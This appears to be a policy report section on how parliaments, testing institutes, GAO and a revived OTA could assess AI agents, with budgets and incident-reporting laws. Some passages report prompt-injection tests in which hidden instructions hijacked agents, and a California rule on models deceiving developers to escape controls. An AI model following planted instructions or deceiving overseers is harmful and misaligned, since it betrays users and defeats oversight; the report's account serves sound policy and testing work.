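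Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) shows what members of a parliament can do themselves. The committee started its inquiry in July 2025, held ten hearings, received more than 70 written submissions and reported in September 2026. It found that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often worse placed to prevent harm. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It described agents as "small, specialised pieces of software", which does not fit an agent that can attempt almost any task on a computer well. The committee admitted that no report can keep pace with AI, and at METR's rate, the time horizon grew about 15-fold during the inquiry.

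The Austrian institute recommended continuous monitoring of agents, which would deal with this problem better than writing reports faster. The work would begin with a short study to examine the legal questions in more depth and define how the monitoring should work. Parliament would then have someone to ask when a new agent appeared, instead of commissioning a study each time.

### What can testing institutes add?

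GAO and ÖAW-ITA could publish quickly because they drew on existing research, but some questions need new experiments. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute described tests of how easily attackers could hijack an agent built on one of Anthropic's models by hiding instructions in the material it read. The strongest previously known attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one the testers had developed with their British counterparts succeeded 81% of the time. A parliamentary office relying on published figures would have greatly underestimated the danger.

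The US AI Safety Institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Developers give it access to their models by agreement. UK AISI is also part of a government department and depends on developers' cooperation for early access. METR relies on donations, and each developer decides what METR's staff may see.

| Body | Access to unreleased models | Usual speed | Whom it answers to | What it mainly studies |
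|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary bodies | Little or none | Months to two years | Legislators | Law, social effects and policy options |
| UK AISI | By agreement with developers | Weeks to months | Ministers | What models can do, and how they behave |
| CAISI | By agreement with developers | Weeks to months | The Commerce Department | Capabilities, security and standards |
| METR | Whatever each developer allows | Days to months | Its board and donors | Capabilities, and how well developers control their models |

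These bodies can work quickly. UK AISI reported on its July incident in August, and METR's staff published their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face within weeks. They could do this because OpenAI gave them access. A developer can refuse a later request or redact evidence, as Anthropic did in October.

Government institutes have a second problem with independence, because ministers may want particular results. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. The finding was useful to anyone choosing a model, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced it as proof that American AI dominates. CAISI would have found it harder to publish the opposite result. A legislature checking the government's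 own AI policy therefore cannot rely on such an institute alone.

Even a perfectly independent tester would leave many questions to others. In the case of the Austrian worry about flights, a testing institute could ask an agent for the cheapest flight 1,000 times and count how often it chose an airline that pays the developer, but it could not decide whether the law should forbid such payments, require the developer to disclose them, or leave customers to change agents. For that, a parliament needs an assessor to compare the options, consult consumers and airlines, and explain who would gain or lose. The assessor might also think of the test, so letting a parliamentary office request experiments from a testing institute would help both.

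Testers may also need someone to investigate them. UK AISI designed and ran the July tests in which agents acted against real people, and wrote the public account of what went wrong. It was frank about its own mistakes, but readers should not have to depend on that frankness. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal that could provide such an investigator in the United States and would also add safeguards for AI agents used by federal agencies.

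The United States tried something similar in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board of officials and outside experts, modelled loosely on air accident investigators. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. But the board could not compel companies to give evidence, and it was based on an executive order rather than a statute. In January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. A new board would be more useful if it could demand records, and establishing it by statute would make it harder to dismiss.

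CAISI may soon have such a law. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put the centre into statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with an appropriation of up to $10 million for 2026. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, admitting that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

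A single set of very long test tasks can cost more than a million dollars. At that price, ten million dollars would pay for fewer than ten sets. The authorisation would not guarantee more, because Congress still has to provide the money in its annual spending bills.

### Does Congress need a new office?

On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), from Rep. Don Beyer's office, gives the sponsors' reasons. The lead sponsor, Mark Takano, said that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future". Sean Casten, who knows about energy, admitted that he could not judge cybersecurity or gene technology equally well.

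The new office would have to answer questions from members of Congress within two weeks (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). It would also study emerging technologies of national importance and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year. That would bring in people who know the latest systems, but an engineer on leave from an AI company would have a conflict of interest when studying that company's agents.

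The sponsors tried to fix OTA's weaknesses in an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023). Any member, not just a committee, could have requested a study. Staff could have given briefings and shared preliminary findings without waiting for the governing board to review them. As far as practicable, the office would have carried out equal numbers of studies for each party's members. This protects against accusations of bias, but it can waste capacity. If one party made 30 requests and the other made 10, strict balance would limit the office to 20 studies even if it had the staff for 40.

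Money is a larger problem. Will notes that the 2026 bill specifies no amount and that the most recent request was for $6 million. House Democrats had asked for the same amount seven years earlier (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). A coalition including the Foundation for American Innovation and the Federation of American Scientists wants $20 million. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) puts OTA's last full budget at $48 million in today's money. OTA had a staff of about 200, so that was roughly $240,000 per employee, including contracts and other costs.

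At that rate, $6 million would pay for 25 people. If each of the 535 members asked one question a year and each answer took one person two weeks, the answers would take 1,070 weeks of work. Twenty-five people working 46 weeks a year would have 1,150 weeks, so the office would have almost no time for anything else. With $20 million it could employ about 83 people, and the same questions would take up 28% of their time. A two-week deadline without enough money would therefore lead the office to answer questions quickly but produce very few studies of agents' long-term effects.

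The office may still need to give quick answers to stay open. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress used it. She cites research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues showing that advice influences decisions only when users see it as credible, legitimate and salient (relevant to what they need at the time). In Goldman's view, OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience. This fits the evidence from 1995, when Congress protected the agencies that more members relied on.

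Cash and Clark also found that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually weaken the others. OTA was able to refuse the Pentagon's request to withdraw its missile defence paper partly because outside experts had reviewed the work. An answer about agents written in two weeks would be harder to defend because it would not have had that review. The office could limit the damage by stating how confident it was and correcting its answers publicly, but it might still lose one party's trust after a few bad mistakes on a partisan subject.

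Members of Congress seem to want help. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from California, on the need to "dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress". It also describes draft bills that lobbyists for AI companies have been circulating. Under one, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An assessment office could tell members within two weeks which known incidents would have met that test. The July attacks probably would not have met it.

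The R Street Institute's letter argues that Congress depends on the companies and agencies it is supposed to check, and that GAO and the Congressional Research Service cannot replace OTA because of their culture, focus and mission. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* explains that GAO's mission is mainly to evaluate existing programmes, while the Congressional Research Service has to answer quickly on every subject before Congress. Since Congress never repealed OTA's founding law, the letter's signatories want Congress to fund OTA at once, possibly in the spending bill due in December, and reform the law separately.

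There is a reasonable case against a new office. GAO already has an experienced technology team, and it published on agents before this bill existed. Goldman writes that OTA needed most of a decade to earn trust, and agents will change a lot before a new office could do the same. A small agency is also easy to abolish, as OTA's history shows. If Congress is willing to spend only $6 million, the money might achieve more by expanding an existing team than by funding an entire new agency with its own director, board and premises.

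The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, 2026), a draft bill from a commission that Congress created, would instead strengthen GAO's team. It would give the team a statute and $13.4 million a year, subject to appropriation. Any member or committee could ask for the team's help, and its director could start some work independently. Staff would watch for important trends and could give classified briefings. The head of GAO would have to grant them "complete research independence". Congress would have to reauthorise the team after ten years, following reports on its effectiveness from the head of GAO and the team's director. Both have a stake in the findings, so an outside review would be better.

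At OTA's cost per employee, $13.4 million would pay for about 56 people, far fewer than the 140 analysts GAO planned for in 2019. GAO could add money from its general budget, but that budget is no longer secure.

In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted 6 to 4 to cut GAO's budget nearly in half, from $811.9 million to $415 million for 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget*. The full Appropriations Committee passed the bill 34 to 28. Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, warned that the agency would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress, which it had provided more than 1,100 times in 2024. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025) reports that about 2,200 employees could have lost their jobs and that GAO might have ended technology assessment.

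The committee's chairman, Tom Cole, said the cut would curb GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". Democrats thought Republicans were punishing GAO for finding that the White House had illegally withheld money. Saving money does not seem to have been the main purpose. The bill would have cut total spending by $281.9 million, excluding the Senate's own items (Congressional Research Service, 2026). GAO alone would have lost about $397 million, so the other recipients together would have gained about $115 million.

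The cut did not take effect. On 10 July the Senate Appropriations Committee approved $812 million for GAO, as MeriTalk reported, and the final law in November kept the agency's funding at about its previous level. House Republicans tried again in May 2026, when the House committee approved $611.9 million for 2027, a cut of $200 million, by the same 34 to 28 vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The whole bill would have saved only $93.2 million, as Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* shows, so GAO was again the main target.

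GAO's technology team was at risk because it shares a budget with auditors who had angered the administration, although the dispute did not concern technology. A separate office would avoid that risk but lose the protection of a large agency with powerful supporters in the Senate. In the same House, a committee vote for CAISI was unanimous, while two votes against GAO split along party lines. This suggests that members of both parties will support technical work on AI, at least while it does not challenge a president.

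GAO's existing team could start assessing agents soonest, and Congress could later move the team's staff to a new office if it funded one. Either group would need the same evidence about how people use agents and what goes wrong.

### Which laws supply the evidence?

California has one of the clearest reporting duties. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A New York law that takes effect in 2027 sets a 72-hour deadline.

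California's definition of an incident leaves out most of what an assessor of agents would want to count. An incident generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in the lobbyists' draft. A developer also has to report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would probably not have to report an agent that paid the wrong suppliers at a thousand companies. The state keeps individual reports confidential but may share them with the federal government.

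Congress may also override the state laws. Roll Call reports that Obernolte is leading work on a draft framework that would pre-empt many of them, establish CAISI in statute and add federal safety rules for the most advanced models. If Congress overrode the states' reporting duties without creating a federal one, it would remove one of the few sources of incident reports. The House Science Committee has approved a bill for a federal programme to track AI flaws, but participation would be voluntary.

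The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. A voluntary code that most leading developers have signed adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act counts harm to health, property, the environment and fundamental rights, so it covers more than California's law. The Act's exemption for research may still exclude incidents during testing. The Act also requires incident reports for high-risk systems, but if ÖAW-ITA is right, few agents will count as high-risk.

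Developers have little reason to report near misses, because a report may bring a fine or bad publicity. Since 1976, American aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots and other staff send confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. An assessment body could collect reports about agents in the same way and publish patterns without naming companies, while regulators continued to legally require reports of serious harm. Voluntary reports could reveal a kind of failure that no one had thought to look for, but they would not give a reliable failure rate, since nobody knows how many events go unreported.

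Laws supply even less information about use. To turn incident counts into rates, an assessor needs to know how many tasks agents carry out, of what kind and with which permissions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their number of monthly users in the EU. The same measure for agents would count a person who asks one question the same as a company whose agents make 10,000 payments a day. A useful rule would require large developers to report every quarter how many tasks their agents carry out, by type, without details of individual customers.

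Evaluators have the strongest access in the EU. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code where necessary. This power is for enforcement, so a parliamentary office cannot use it for its own inquiries, but the office could build on whatever the Commission publishes. UK AISI and CAISI still rely largely on agreements for access.

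Congress could learn most easily about the AI agents that federal agencies use, because GAO already has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue if they refuse to provide them. GAO would not need a developer's consent to ask each agency which agents it runs, what permissions they have, how many tasks they complete and what has gone wrong. Government work is only part of what agents do, but it includes benefits, tax and procurement, where mistakes can hurt many people. *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability*, a letter from the government watchdog POGO, warns that the House's spending bill for 2027 would limit GAO's ability to sue for agencies' records.
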